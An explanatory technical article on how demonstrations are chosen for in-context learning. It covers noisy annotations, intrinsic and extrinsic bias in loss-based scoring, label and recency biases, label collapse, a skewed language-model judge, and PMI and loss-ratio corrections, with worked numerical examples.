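# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias in Choosing Examples for In-Context Learning, and How Extrinsic Bias Is Estimated and Corrected

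## Prompt examples, model probabilities and the two kinds of bias

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Users can give the model a new task without retraining it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question. This practice is called in-context learning, and each worked example, a query with its answer, is called a demonstration. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, called this few-shot learning and typically fitted 10 to 100 demonstrations into a prompt.

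A short prompt for question answering can open with a demonstration, such as "Question: what do the 3 dots mean in math" followed by "Answer: the therefore sign". The user's own question comes next, for example "Question: what does an upside-down A mean in math", followed by "Answer:" with nothing after it. The model continues the text from there, and the continuation is taken as its answer. *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Liang, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses this template in its experiments. The demonstration shows the kind of task and the format of the answer, which is a short phrase rather than a full sentence. The model's parameters do not change, so any guidance about the task comes from the prompt, and a badly chosen demonstration can skew the answer.

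### Choosing demonstrations from a pool

Demonstrations usually come from a pool, a larger dataset in which every query has a recorded answer, called an annotation. Liang and colleagues used pools of 1,261 to 20,000 entries. Only a few entries fit in a prompt, so researchers use a selection rule to choose them. Three rules recur in this literature.

Random selection draws entries from the pool without regard to the new query. It is the usual baseline.

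TopK selection takes the k entries whose queries are closest to the new one. Closeness is measured between embeddings, lists of numbers that a text encoder produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tested this on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia pages. GPT-3 scored 46.0 with the ten nearest entries as demonstrations and 31.0 with the ten farthest. The score is exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring articles and punctuation. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, selection by similarity has since become the most common practice.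 Some versions train the encoder specifically to select demonstrations.

The nearest entries are often near-copies of one another, and a second copy adds little. A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. It starts from a matrix of similarities between entries and gives each set a probability proportional to the determinant of that set's part of the matrix. For two entries with similarity s, and ones on the diagonal, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.99 when s is 0.1 and 0.19 when s is 0.9.

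Selecting for variety alone would fill the prompt with unrelated material, so Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, also gave each entry a score r for its relevance to the new query. In the basic form of their rule, a pair's weight becomes r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²), where s is the similarity between the two entries. Two near-copies with relevance 0.9 each and similarity 0.95 have a weight of about 0.06. Replacing one of them with an entry of relevance 0.7 whose similarity to the other is 0.3 raises the weight to about 0.36, although the new entry is less relevant. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable for large pools, so Ye and colleagues shortlist the nearest entries (100, for example) and add them greedily, each time taking the one that raises the weight most.

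All three rules select examples without checking whether the annotation is right. TopK compares queries only with other queries, and the DPP of Ye and colleagues also leaves labels out of its embeddings. A highly relevant question therefore goes into the prompt even if its answer is wrong.

### Wrong annotations

Example pools contain wrong answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, point out that researchers often build these pools with crowdworkers or language models because perfectly correct annotation is expensive, especially when the answers are free text. They call the resulting errors noise and divide them into two types.

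Irrelevant noise is a wrong annotation with no connection to the query, and relevant noise is a wrong annotation that is plausible for the query. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about who the mother is in the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother*. The correct annotation is "Tracy McConnell", the irrelevant one is "Moreirense F.C.", a Portuguese football club, and the relevant one is "Barney Stinson is the mother", which names another character in the show. For a science question about how many sperm it takes to fertilise an egg, the correct annotation is "1", the irrelevant one is "open clusters" and the relevant one is "3".

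These errors are artificial. Liang and colleagues follow the procedure of Gao and colleagues, who took irrelevant wrong answers from a different task and had ChatGPT generate the relevant wrong answers. Experimenters can then set the noise ratio, the share of the pool with wrong annotations, and they know which entries they corrupted. But a wrong annotation can differ from the correct one in form as well as in truth. For example, "Barney Stinson is the mother" is a full sentence, while the correct annotation is just a name. A "clean" entry is one the experimenters did not change, so its answer may still not fit the question. In one clean example, the question asks where the NFL's Redskins are from, and the recorded answer is "Washington Redskins". In another, the question asks for a college football team's 2012 schedule, and the answer is the name of the university.

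Which type of noise does more harm seems to depend on the task. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant noise was more damaging in text generation. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that plausible wrong labels reduced accuracy the most in tasks where the model picks from a set of options.

### Loss and perplexity

Checking thousands of annotations by hand is slow. The probability that a language model assigns to each recorded answer, given its query, looks like a faster way to check them.

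Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer y after a query x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since every further token multiplies in a number below one, long answers come out improbable simply for being long. Liang and colleagues therefore use the per-token loss, the average negative logarithm over the T tokens of the answer:

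L(y|x) = −(1/T) × [log P(y₁|x) + log P(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Suppose the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.09. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.609, 0.693 and 0.105, which sum to 2.408, so the per-token loss is 0.80. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 is more than three times as probable, but its loss is 1.20, so the three-token answer is more expected by this measure.

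Perplexity is the exponential of such an average. For the three-token answer it is e^0.80, or about 2.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Loss and perplexity always rank texts in the same order if both average over the same tokens, but in this literature they don't always do so. Gao and colleagues compute perplexity over the query and answer together, whereas L(y|x) averages over the answer alone. With a twelve-token question and a two-token answer, the question accounts for twelve of the fourteen terms in their average, so an oddly worded question raises the perplexity of a good demonstration.

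The argument for using these numbers to find wrong annotations is that a well-trained model should give the correct answer to a query a higher probability, and hence a lower loss, than a wrong one. Gao and colleagues explain this by co-occurrence. "Earth" seldom appears in text near "cells" and "organ", so a model should give it a low probability after a question about the smallest unit of an organ. The method requires no training, and each experiment in Liang and colleagues took under half an hour on a single graphics card. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) follows Gao and colleagues in treating high perplexity as a sign of noisy demonstrations.

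The assumption holds on average. Gao and colleagues measured higher perplexity for wrong annotations on four datasets, but they called the difference marginal. When Liang and colleagues plotted L(y|x) for correct and wrong annotations from Natural Questions, the two distributions overlapped so heavily that an entry's loss was almost useless for judging whether its annotation was right.

One problem is that the argument compares two answers to the same query, but a pool records only one answer per query. Ranking the entries therefore means comparing, for example, the loss of "Tracy McConnell" as the answer to a question about a sitcom with the loss of "1" as the answer to a question about biology. These losses differ for many reasons besides correctness, and Liang and colleagues single out two of them.

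### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Intrinsic bias is the distortion of L(y|x) that comes from how probable the answer y is under the model, whatever the query. Another corrupted entry in Liang and colleagues gives "the Bee Gees" as the answer to the question about the Redskins. The band's name is common in ordinary text, so a model assigns "Gees" a high probability after "the Bee", even if the question was about American football. "Tracy" could precede many different surnames. A common wrong answer can therefore have a lower loss than an obscure right one, even for the same query. Liang and colleagues call the bias intrinsic because it comes from the annotation, which is part of the demonstration itself. They correct for it by comparing L(y|x) with the loss of the same answer when no query precedes it.

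Extrinsic bias is the distortion caused by the model's uneven knowledge of different subject areas. It remains after the correction for intrinsic bias and matters when comparing demonstrations from different areas. With Gemma-2b, a small Google model, correct answers about dates had a clearly higher average corrected loss than correct answers about sports teams, so a single cut-off for both would discard good date questions as noise. Liang and colleagues call this bias extrinsic because it comes from the demonstration's subject area. They formally define it as the unweighted average of the corrected losses of all query-answer pairs within a certain distance of the demonstration. When this average is high, a high corrected loss in that neighbourhood is weaker evidence of an error. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they estimate it by pairing the original query with substitute answers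 drawn from a corpus and averaging the corrected losses of those pairs.

### Label bias, and other uses of the two words

Extrinsic bias is a property of a subject area. It differs from label bias, which is a model's tilt towards certain labels regardless of the query. For example, if a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the review is blank, it has a label bias that will also affect its output on real reviews. The two biases are easy to confuse because extrinsic bias is estimated using substitute answers, but these serve only to gauge what level of loss is normal around a given query. Averaging over them yields one number per demonstration, whereas an estimate of label bias yields one number per label. If anything, label bias is more like intrinsic bias, since both can arise because some answer text was common in the training data.

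Other research on prompting uses the word "intrinsic" more broadly. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) use it for any bias a model has acquired from imbalances in its training text. They test for this bias with meaningless inputs, such as "A message without purpose", and expect an unbiased model to give every label the same probability. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) distinguish "model-intrinsic bias", a tendency to predict label tokens that were frequent in training, from "contextual bias", which the demonstrations introduce, for instance by showing one label more often than the others. Both papers therefore distinguish bias in the model from bias introduced by the prompt. Liang and colleagues instead distinguish bias related to the answer text from bias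 related to the subject area, and both are present before any demonstrations are added to the prompt. Even their extrinsic bias would arguably count as intrinsic under the definition He and colleagues use.

Fairness research uses the terms intrinsic and extrinsic bias differently. There, intrinsic bias lies in a model's internal representations, for example in the geometry of its word embeddings. Extrinsic bias appears in an application, for example when a classifier misses more true cases among women than among men. Researchers in that field have long studied whether measurements of one predict the other. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reported no correlation, and Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, found no dependable correlation across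 19 language models. Later studies disagree with one another, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. These findings do not apply to the biases that Liang and colleagues describe, which concern the scoring of question-answer pairs, not social groups.

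## Why prompt examples skew a model's answers

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that demonstrations influence a model's answers because the model uses them to infer a hidden task. Different kinds of documents follow different patterns. A short biography usually moves from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer the kind of document from the opening sentences, so training on ordinary text rewards this inference. The model can then use the demonstrations in a prompt as evidence about the task in the same way.

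Their example prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true. On this account, the probability of an answer is an average over possible tasks, weighted by how well each task fits the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

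Suppose there are only two possible tasks, giving nationalities and giving occupations, and both start out equally probable. If each of the two demonstrations is ten times as probable under the nationality task, the odds become 100 to 1 in its favor, and it gets a weight of 0.99. The prediction is then almost the same as if the prompt had named the task.

Prompts string together unrelated examples in a way that ordinary text does not. A real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such jump can mislead the model's inference about the task. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still converges on the best possible one as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the task than the jumps obscure. Longer demonstrations help, and even one with a wrong answer can help identify the task, because its query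 also carries information.

The proof assumes that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, processes in which an unseen state changes from word to word with fixed probabilities. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, generated from five hidden tasks. The networks learned from demonstrations, except when the training text contained only one task or the prompts used tasks absent from training.

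Real language is far less regular. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, dropped the Markov assumption and tested real models. They trained a few artificial tokens to stand for each task, then picked the demonstrations from which a small model could best predict those tokens. The same demonstrations improved the average accuracy of eight GPT models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on eight classification datasets. This result fits the hidden-task account, although examples typical of a task could help for other reasons.

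Xie and colleagues focus on which task the model infers, but the same reasoning applies to how often each answer should occur. Suppose three of four demonstrations are positive film reviews. If every share of positive reviews was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an expected share of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. An ambiguous review then has a 0.67 probability of being positive, and a mildly negative one can also be judged more likely positive than negative. This inference would be sound if the demonstrations were a random sample of the reviews to come. A selection rule such as TopK does not sample randomly, so the proportions in the prompt may reflect only the rule.

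That calculation ignores the order of the examples, but order strongly affects a model's answers in practice, so the Bayesian account is at best an approximation. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites further evidence against a strictly Bayesian account. When order carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example drawn from that prediction. Researchers found that language models violate this condition.

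### Three tilts in GPT-3

The best-known measurements of how demonstrations bias a model's answers come from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They mainly tested a small version of GPT-3 (2.7 billion parameters) on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be labelled positive or negative. Reordering four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases.

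Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give answers that appear often in the prompt. When the prompt had more positive than negative demonstrations, GPT-3 answered "Positive" far too often on a balanced test set. The bias also appeared when the model completed facts such as "Obama was born in". Given four demonstrations, it repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. This bias could make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that demonstration's topic.

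Recency bias is a model's tendency to favor answers near the end of the prompt, and it can prevail even when another answer is more common in the demonstrations. After three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. In the fact-completion task, the model overused the first demonstration's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the fourth's by 16.1.

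Common-token bias, the closest of the three biases to intrinsic bias, comes from the training text rather than the prompt. GPT-3 predicted the DBPedia topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it.

Together, the three biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 labeled too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but it could still distinguish positive from negative reviews, since its accuracy was 94% with a cut-off of 0.68.

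Small models newer than GPT-3 are also sensitive to the labels in their prompts. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested five of them on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained a single example, one labelled "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) gave the best results in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Mistral accounted for three of the four exceptions, one on each dataset.

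### Whether the labels have to be right

If demonstrations mainly identify the task, their labels might not need to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the labels with random ones from the same task. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models, with each model used both to predict the label from the text and to predict the text from the label. With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

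On a task with two labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are correct by chance, so using random labels is a milder test than it sounds. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong. With these, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the queries in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the models predicted labels from text, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the task. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. This fits the hidden-task account, in which all three are evidence about the task.

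Later work limited the finding considerably. Min and colleagues had averaged over datasets, and *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that the effect of wrong labels varied widely between them. Across 17 classification datasets, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points, or roughly 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On a hate-speech dataset, the gap for GPT-J was as large as 80 points. On a few datasets, wrong labels made almost no difference or even helped slightly, but on these the model tended to barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so its accuracy had little room to fall. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) similarly found that where demonstrations lifted a model above guessing, randomising their labels usually made its predictions significantly worse.

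Larger models learn more from demonstrations, so wrong demonstrations also mislead them more. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped the two labels in the demonstrations and scored the models against the true labels. Large models followed the swapped labels, and their accuracy fell well below 50%. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the label words. GPT-3 models were in between, with accuracy at about the level of guessing.

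The effect of random labels also depends on how the demonstrations are selected. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) instead chose demonstrations for their similarity to the query, and found that random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets tested. Selection by similarity is now the most common practice, so this result is more relevant to a real pool than Min and colleagues' result.

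The debate has not produced a simple rule. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that random labels sometimes have a limited effect, but that models can also learn new label mappings and lose accuracy from corrupted ones. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found similarly mixed results in models that process sound. Shuffling the labels did not affect whether answers had the right format and barely changed emotion recognition, but it made speech recognition noticeably worse.

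The choice of label words can affect a model's answers even when the correctness of the labels does not. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy fell to 12% or less when every demonstration had the same label. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex", the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The paper treats this as a challenge to the Bayesian account because varied nonsense should be uninformative. But "answer with one of these words" is itself a possible task, and the objection depends on the assumption that a Bayesian learner would rule it out.

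### Label collapse

Balancing the labels in a prompt removes the majority label, but it does not guarantee balanced answers. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied an extreme failure in which a model gives the same label for every query. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right. The other three (LLaDA, its chat version and iLLaDA) are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps.

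Guo and Yuan used 20 pairs of label words, including "positive/negative", "circle/square" and "ancient/modern". For ten of the pairs, they kept the same film reviews and changed only the label words, so a review such as "makes for a pretty unpleasant viewing experience" could be labelled "negative", "modern" or "slow". They put the demonstrations in four orders: alternating between the labels, all of one label before the other, in blocks of three, and shuffled. When the number of demonstrations was even, both labels appeared equally often in every order. They tested each combination of model, word pair, order and number of demonstrations on 200 queries.

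All five models heavily favored one label on some label pairs. With "circle/square", more than 80% of the answers were "circle" in 170 of the 172 conditions with at least four demonstrations. Nobody would use those labels in practice, but "positive/negative" also skewed the answers. With eight alternating demonstrations, four of the five models answered "positive" 88 to 91% of the time, and only iLLaDA stayed balanced. "Strong/weak" was the only pair that worked for every model.

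For some label pairs, changing the order of the demonstrations reversed the result. With "ancient/modern", three models answered almost nothing but "ancient" when the labels alternated, but all five mostly answered "modern" when the "ancient" demonstrations came first and the "modern" ones last. This looks like recency bias, although some alternating prompts tilted the models away from the final label. Order made no difference where models collapsed most strongly onto one label. For example, iLLaDA never answered "safe" in its 51 conditions with "safe/unsafe".

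Part of the skew exists before the prompt includes any demonstrations. Guo and Yuan gave models a query without demonstrations and compared the probabilities of the two label words. The more probable word also won in 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed. Word frequency was a much worse predictor. When one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the more common word won in only 7 of 14 cases.

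This result seems to conflict with the correlation that Zhao and colleagues found for topic names, but the two are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues measured predictions without demonstrations, on one dataset with one model, and 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In practice, anyone correcting for familiar answers should measure familiarity with the model's own probabilities instead of word counts. Even those probabilities are less predictive when there are more options. In news classification with four labels, the label the model initially favoured won in 33% of the collapsed conditions, against 25% expected by chance.

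Accuracy alone does not distinguish this failure from random guessing. If half of 200 reviews are positive, a model that always answers "positive" gets 100 right, or 50%, and a model that guesses at random scores about the same. Someone who sees only the 50% may conclude that the task is too hard and add more demonstrations, which did not help in several of the tested cases.

Guo and Yuan therefore also recorded the separation, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two label words:

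separation = log [P(first label) / P(second label)]

Suppose the separation is 6 for a positive review and 4 for a negative one. The model answers "positive" both times, but its probabilities still differ between the reviews, so a calibration method could recover the right answers by subtracting a constant such as 5. If the separation is 5 for both reviews, accuracy is also 50%, but subtracting a constant can't recover the right answers because the probabilities are the same. A separation beyond 3 in either direction, or odds of about 20 to 1, identified collapse with 92.5% precision and detected 84.7% of the cases. Counting the model's answers would also reveal a collapse, but wouldn't show which of these two situations caused it.

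The models in this study are much smaller than the leading ones, and Guo and Yuan used one template and one set of demonstrations for each pair. How often larger models collapse is unknown.

### A judge that accepts too many answers

Skewed answers can also distort the scores researchers use to compare systems. Many researchers now have a language model judge whether another model's answer matches a reference answer, and they often put a few sample verdicts in the judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied the share of "Yes" verdicts among four such samples. Llama-3.1-8B judged a separate model's answers to questions about videos.

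The answers to 200 questions from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, stayed the same while the sample verdicts changed. Two people also judged every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements. The table shows the percentage of answers accepted.

| "Yes" share among the samples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 50%, first set | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| 50%, second set | 55.0 | 66.0 |
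| 75% | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | 63.5 |

With 75% "Yes" samples in the prompt, the judge accepted far more answers than the human consensus did. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. A prompt skewed toward "Yes" could therefore make a system look much better than it is. With 25% "Yes" samples, acceptance stayed within 1.5 points of the human figure on both datasets, so this skew did not make a system look worse.

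The whole result depends on one set of four samples, which differed from the others in a second way. It had two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about timing and two about causes. The answers were kept fixed, so the judge's prompt caused the jump, but the result doesn't show which feature of the prompt was responsible.

Ahmad and colleagues give two more reasons to think the verdicts are the cause. First, accuracy differed by only about 9 points between types of question, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. But that comparison concerns the questions being judged, not the samples in the prompt. Second, with a single sample, "Yes" sets scored 5.1 points higher than "No" sets on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA, and one of the "Yes" sets had the ordinary mix of questions. This is better evidence, although there were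 only two sets of each kind, and the model answering the questions also saw the samples in those runs. The verdicts are still the most likely cause, but confirming this would take several "Yes"-heavy sets with a matching mix of questions.

The one-sidedness is less well explained. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "Yes", so "No" samples must first cancel this bias. With balanced samples, however, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. Alternatively, many rejected answers and few accepted ones may have been close to the judge's cut-off, so equal shifts towards "Yes" and "No" would change different numbers of verdicts. The researchers did not record the probabilities needed to settle the question.

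### Copying wrong answers in free text

Free-text answers have no fixed list of labels for a model to favour, but the model can still copy an answer from a demonstration. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the query asks Llama-2-7B for the smallest structural and functional units of living things, and the demonstration asks a similar question about the smallest unit of an organ. The model answered "Cells" when the demonstration's annotation was "Cells", "Earth" when they changed it to "Earth", and "tissues" when they changed it to "tissues". It copied the wrong answers even though the query came with a passage explaining that all life is built of cells, so its correct answer may have been a copy as well.

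Wrong annotations in the example pool lower scores across whole datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, TopK selection gave an exact-match score of 68.62 with a clean pool. When 60% of the annotations were wrong, the score fell to 29.31 with irrelevant noise and 49.47 with relevant noise. The table compares TopK with random selection on SciQ, Natural Questions and GeoQuery, which requires the model to turn geography questions into database queries.

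| Dataset and selection rule | Clean pool | 60% irrelevant noise | 60% relevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, random | 68.15 | 28.21 | 49.54 |
| SciQ, TopK | 68.62 | 29.31 | 49.47 |
| Natural Questions, random | 14.51 | 4.23 | 6.40 |
| Natural Questions, TopK | 20.25 | 5.90 | 8.50 |
| GeoQuery, random | 27.97 | 14.10 | 26.25 |
| GeoQuery, TopK | 44.17 | 9.96 | 34.90 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that relevant noise does less harm because a plausible wrong answer still helps the model recognise the task. The hidden-task account implies the same. Irrelevant noise comes from a different task, so both the answer and the kind of answer are wrong. It resembles the random English words that Min and colleagues used as labels, whereas their random labels from the right task are closer to relevant noise. Part of the apparent conflict between the two papers may therefore come from their different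 definitions of a wrong answer.

With noisy pools, eight demonstrations generally gave lower scores than two, so adding demonstrations did not dilute the errors. Using TopK to choose more relevant demonstrations did not solve the problem either. On Natural Questions, TopK's lead over random selection shrank from almost 6 points to less than 2 with irrelevant noise, and on GeoQuery it went from 16 points ahead to 4 points behind.

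Gao and colleagues saw a related pattern in classification. With randomly selected demonstrations, wrong labels barely affected accuracy on film reviews and news topics, but they lowered it considerably when TopK or DPP selected the demonstrations. This agrees with the earlier result for similar demonstrations and random labels. A likely reason is that a model more readily reuses a demonstration's label when the demonstration resembles the new input, which helps if the label is right and hurts if it is wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the similarity search and added a check that compares each selected demonstration's perplexity with that of its nearest neighbours in the pool.

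## Correcting for the model's familiarity with an answer

Intrinsic bias can give a familiar wrong answer a lower loss than an obscure right one. Suppose that, for the question about who the mother is in *How I Met Your Mother*, the per-token loss L(y|x) is 2.0 for "the Bee Gees" and 2.4 for "Tracy McConnell". Choosing by loss alone would then select "the Bee Gees". Cases like this help explain why the losses of right and wrong annotations from Natural Questions overlap so heavily.

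Liang and colleagues correct for this by also measuring the loss of the answer with no query before it:

L(y) = −(1/T) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂|y₁) + … + log P(y_T|y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

They then divide one loss by the other:

intrinsic-corrected loss = L(y|x) / L(y)

A ratio of 1 means the query did not change how expected the answer was. The query made the answer more expected if the ratio is below 1, and less expected if it is above 1. Suppose L(y) is 2.2 for the band and 6.0 for the character.

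| Answer | Loss with the query | Loss without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the Bee Gees" (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| "Tracy McConnell" (right) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.40 |

The question barely changes the loss on the band's name but cuts the loss on the character's name by 60%, so the correction reverses the ranking.

The correction can also reverse a ranking that was right. For the question about how many sperm it takes to fertilise an egg, suppose that the loss of the right answer, "1", falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and that the loss of a wrong answer, "hundreds of millions", falls from 5.0 to 2.0. The right answer has the lower raw loss, but its ratio is 0.50 and the wrong answer's is 0.40, so the correction ranks the wrong answer first. Liang and colleagues expect a right answer to have a lower ratio than a wrong answer to the same query, but they do not prove it. An answer can be common because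 it is often right, and dividing by L(y) removes that information along with the bias.

### Pointwise mutual information

An older correction subtracts log-probabilities instead of dividing losses. The result is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y)

This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the query makes the answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, applied it to multiple-choice questions for a slightly different reason. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including different wordings of the same idea, and the paper's title refers to the competition between these wordings. One of the questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". Much of the model's probability can go to "bathtub", which is not an option,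 and the wrong option "puddle" may then score higher than "whirlpool bath". Since "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase with or without the question, subtracting log P(y) compensates for this.

With the largest GPT-3 and no demonstrations, PMI raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. Across eight model sizes, it scored best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets. But on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among that dataset's answers, which suggests that familiarity was a useful clue.

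They also tried to show that PMI's gain came from correcting surface form competition. COPA is a dataset of causes and effects, with items such as "The bar closed because", followed by "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed the items so that the model scored the same words ("the bar closed") after each possible cause. No wordings compete in this version, so if their explanation is right, plain probability should do about as well on it as PMI does on the original. Averaged over the eight models, plain probability scored 71.9% on the original and 72.7% on the reversed version, while PMI scored 74.8% on the original. Removing the competition recovered only about a quarter of PMI's gain. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered the scores, but the gain may also have other explanations, including plain familiarity with the answer.

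Later work narrowed the conditions under which PMI helps. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on three datasets. PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, but when the prompt also listed the options, it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared PMI with raw log-probabilities and with log-probabilities averaged per character, measuring how clearly each method's scores stood out from chance. PMI won 66% of the comparisons on models with 2 billion parameters, but only 17% on three models with 7 to 9 billion, although Qian and colleagues consider three models too few for a firm conclusion.

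A pool of free-text annotations is more like the favourable case, since the prompt lists no options. Liang and colleagues score with small models, of at most about 7 billion parameters. Whether the correction would help as much with a much larger model is an open question.

### Ratio or difference

PMI is a sum over all the tokens in an answer. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives L(y) − L(y|x), the difference between the two losses whose ratio Liang and colleagues use. The ratio and the difference always match on whether the query made an answer more or less expected, but they can differ on which of two answers gained more.

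| | Loss without the query | Loss with it | Ratio (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Second answer | 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.2 |

The second answer is better by the ratio and the first by the difference. The query made each token of the first answer about 55 times more probable on average (e⁴) and each token of the second about 3.3 times (e^1.2). Using the difference assumes that the same multiplication of probability is equally good evidence of a match, whatever the starting probability, while using the ratio assumes that the evidence depends on the share of the original loss that the query removes.

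The difference puts familiar answers at a disadvantage. A loss cannot fall below zero, so the second answer's difference could never exceed 2, even if the query made that answer certain. The first answer's difference is already 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the same problem when they say that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low PMI. The ratio does not have this limit, because any answer that becomes certain gets a ratio of 0.

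The ratio is unreliable when L(y) is close to zero, and undefined when L(y) is zero. If an answer has a loss of 0.05 without the query and 0.10 with it, the average probability of its tokens has only fallen from about 0.95 to 0.90, but the ratio is 2, which looks like a severe mismatch. More generally, a change of 0.2 in L(y|x), perhaps from an oddly worded question, moves the ratio by 0.03 when L(y) is 6 and by 0.4 when L(y) is 0.5.

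Short answers seldom have an L(y) that close to zero, because their first token is hard to predict with no text before it. Suppose the first token has a loss of 6 and every later one a loss of 0.02. A two-token answer then has an L(y) of 3.01, while a thirty-token answer has 0.22. The danger is greatest for long, well-known strings such as quotations and official titles.

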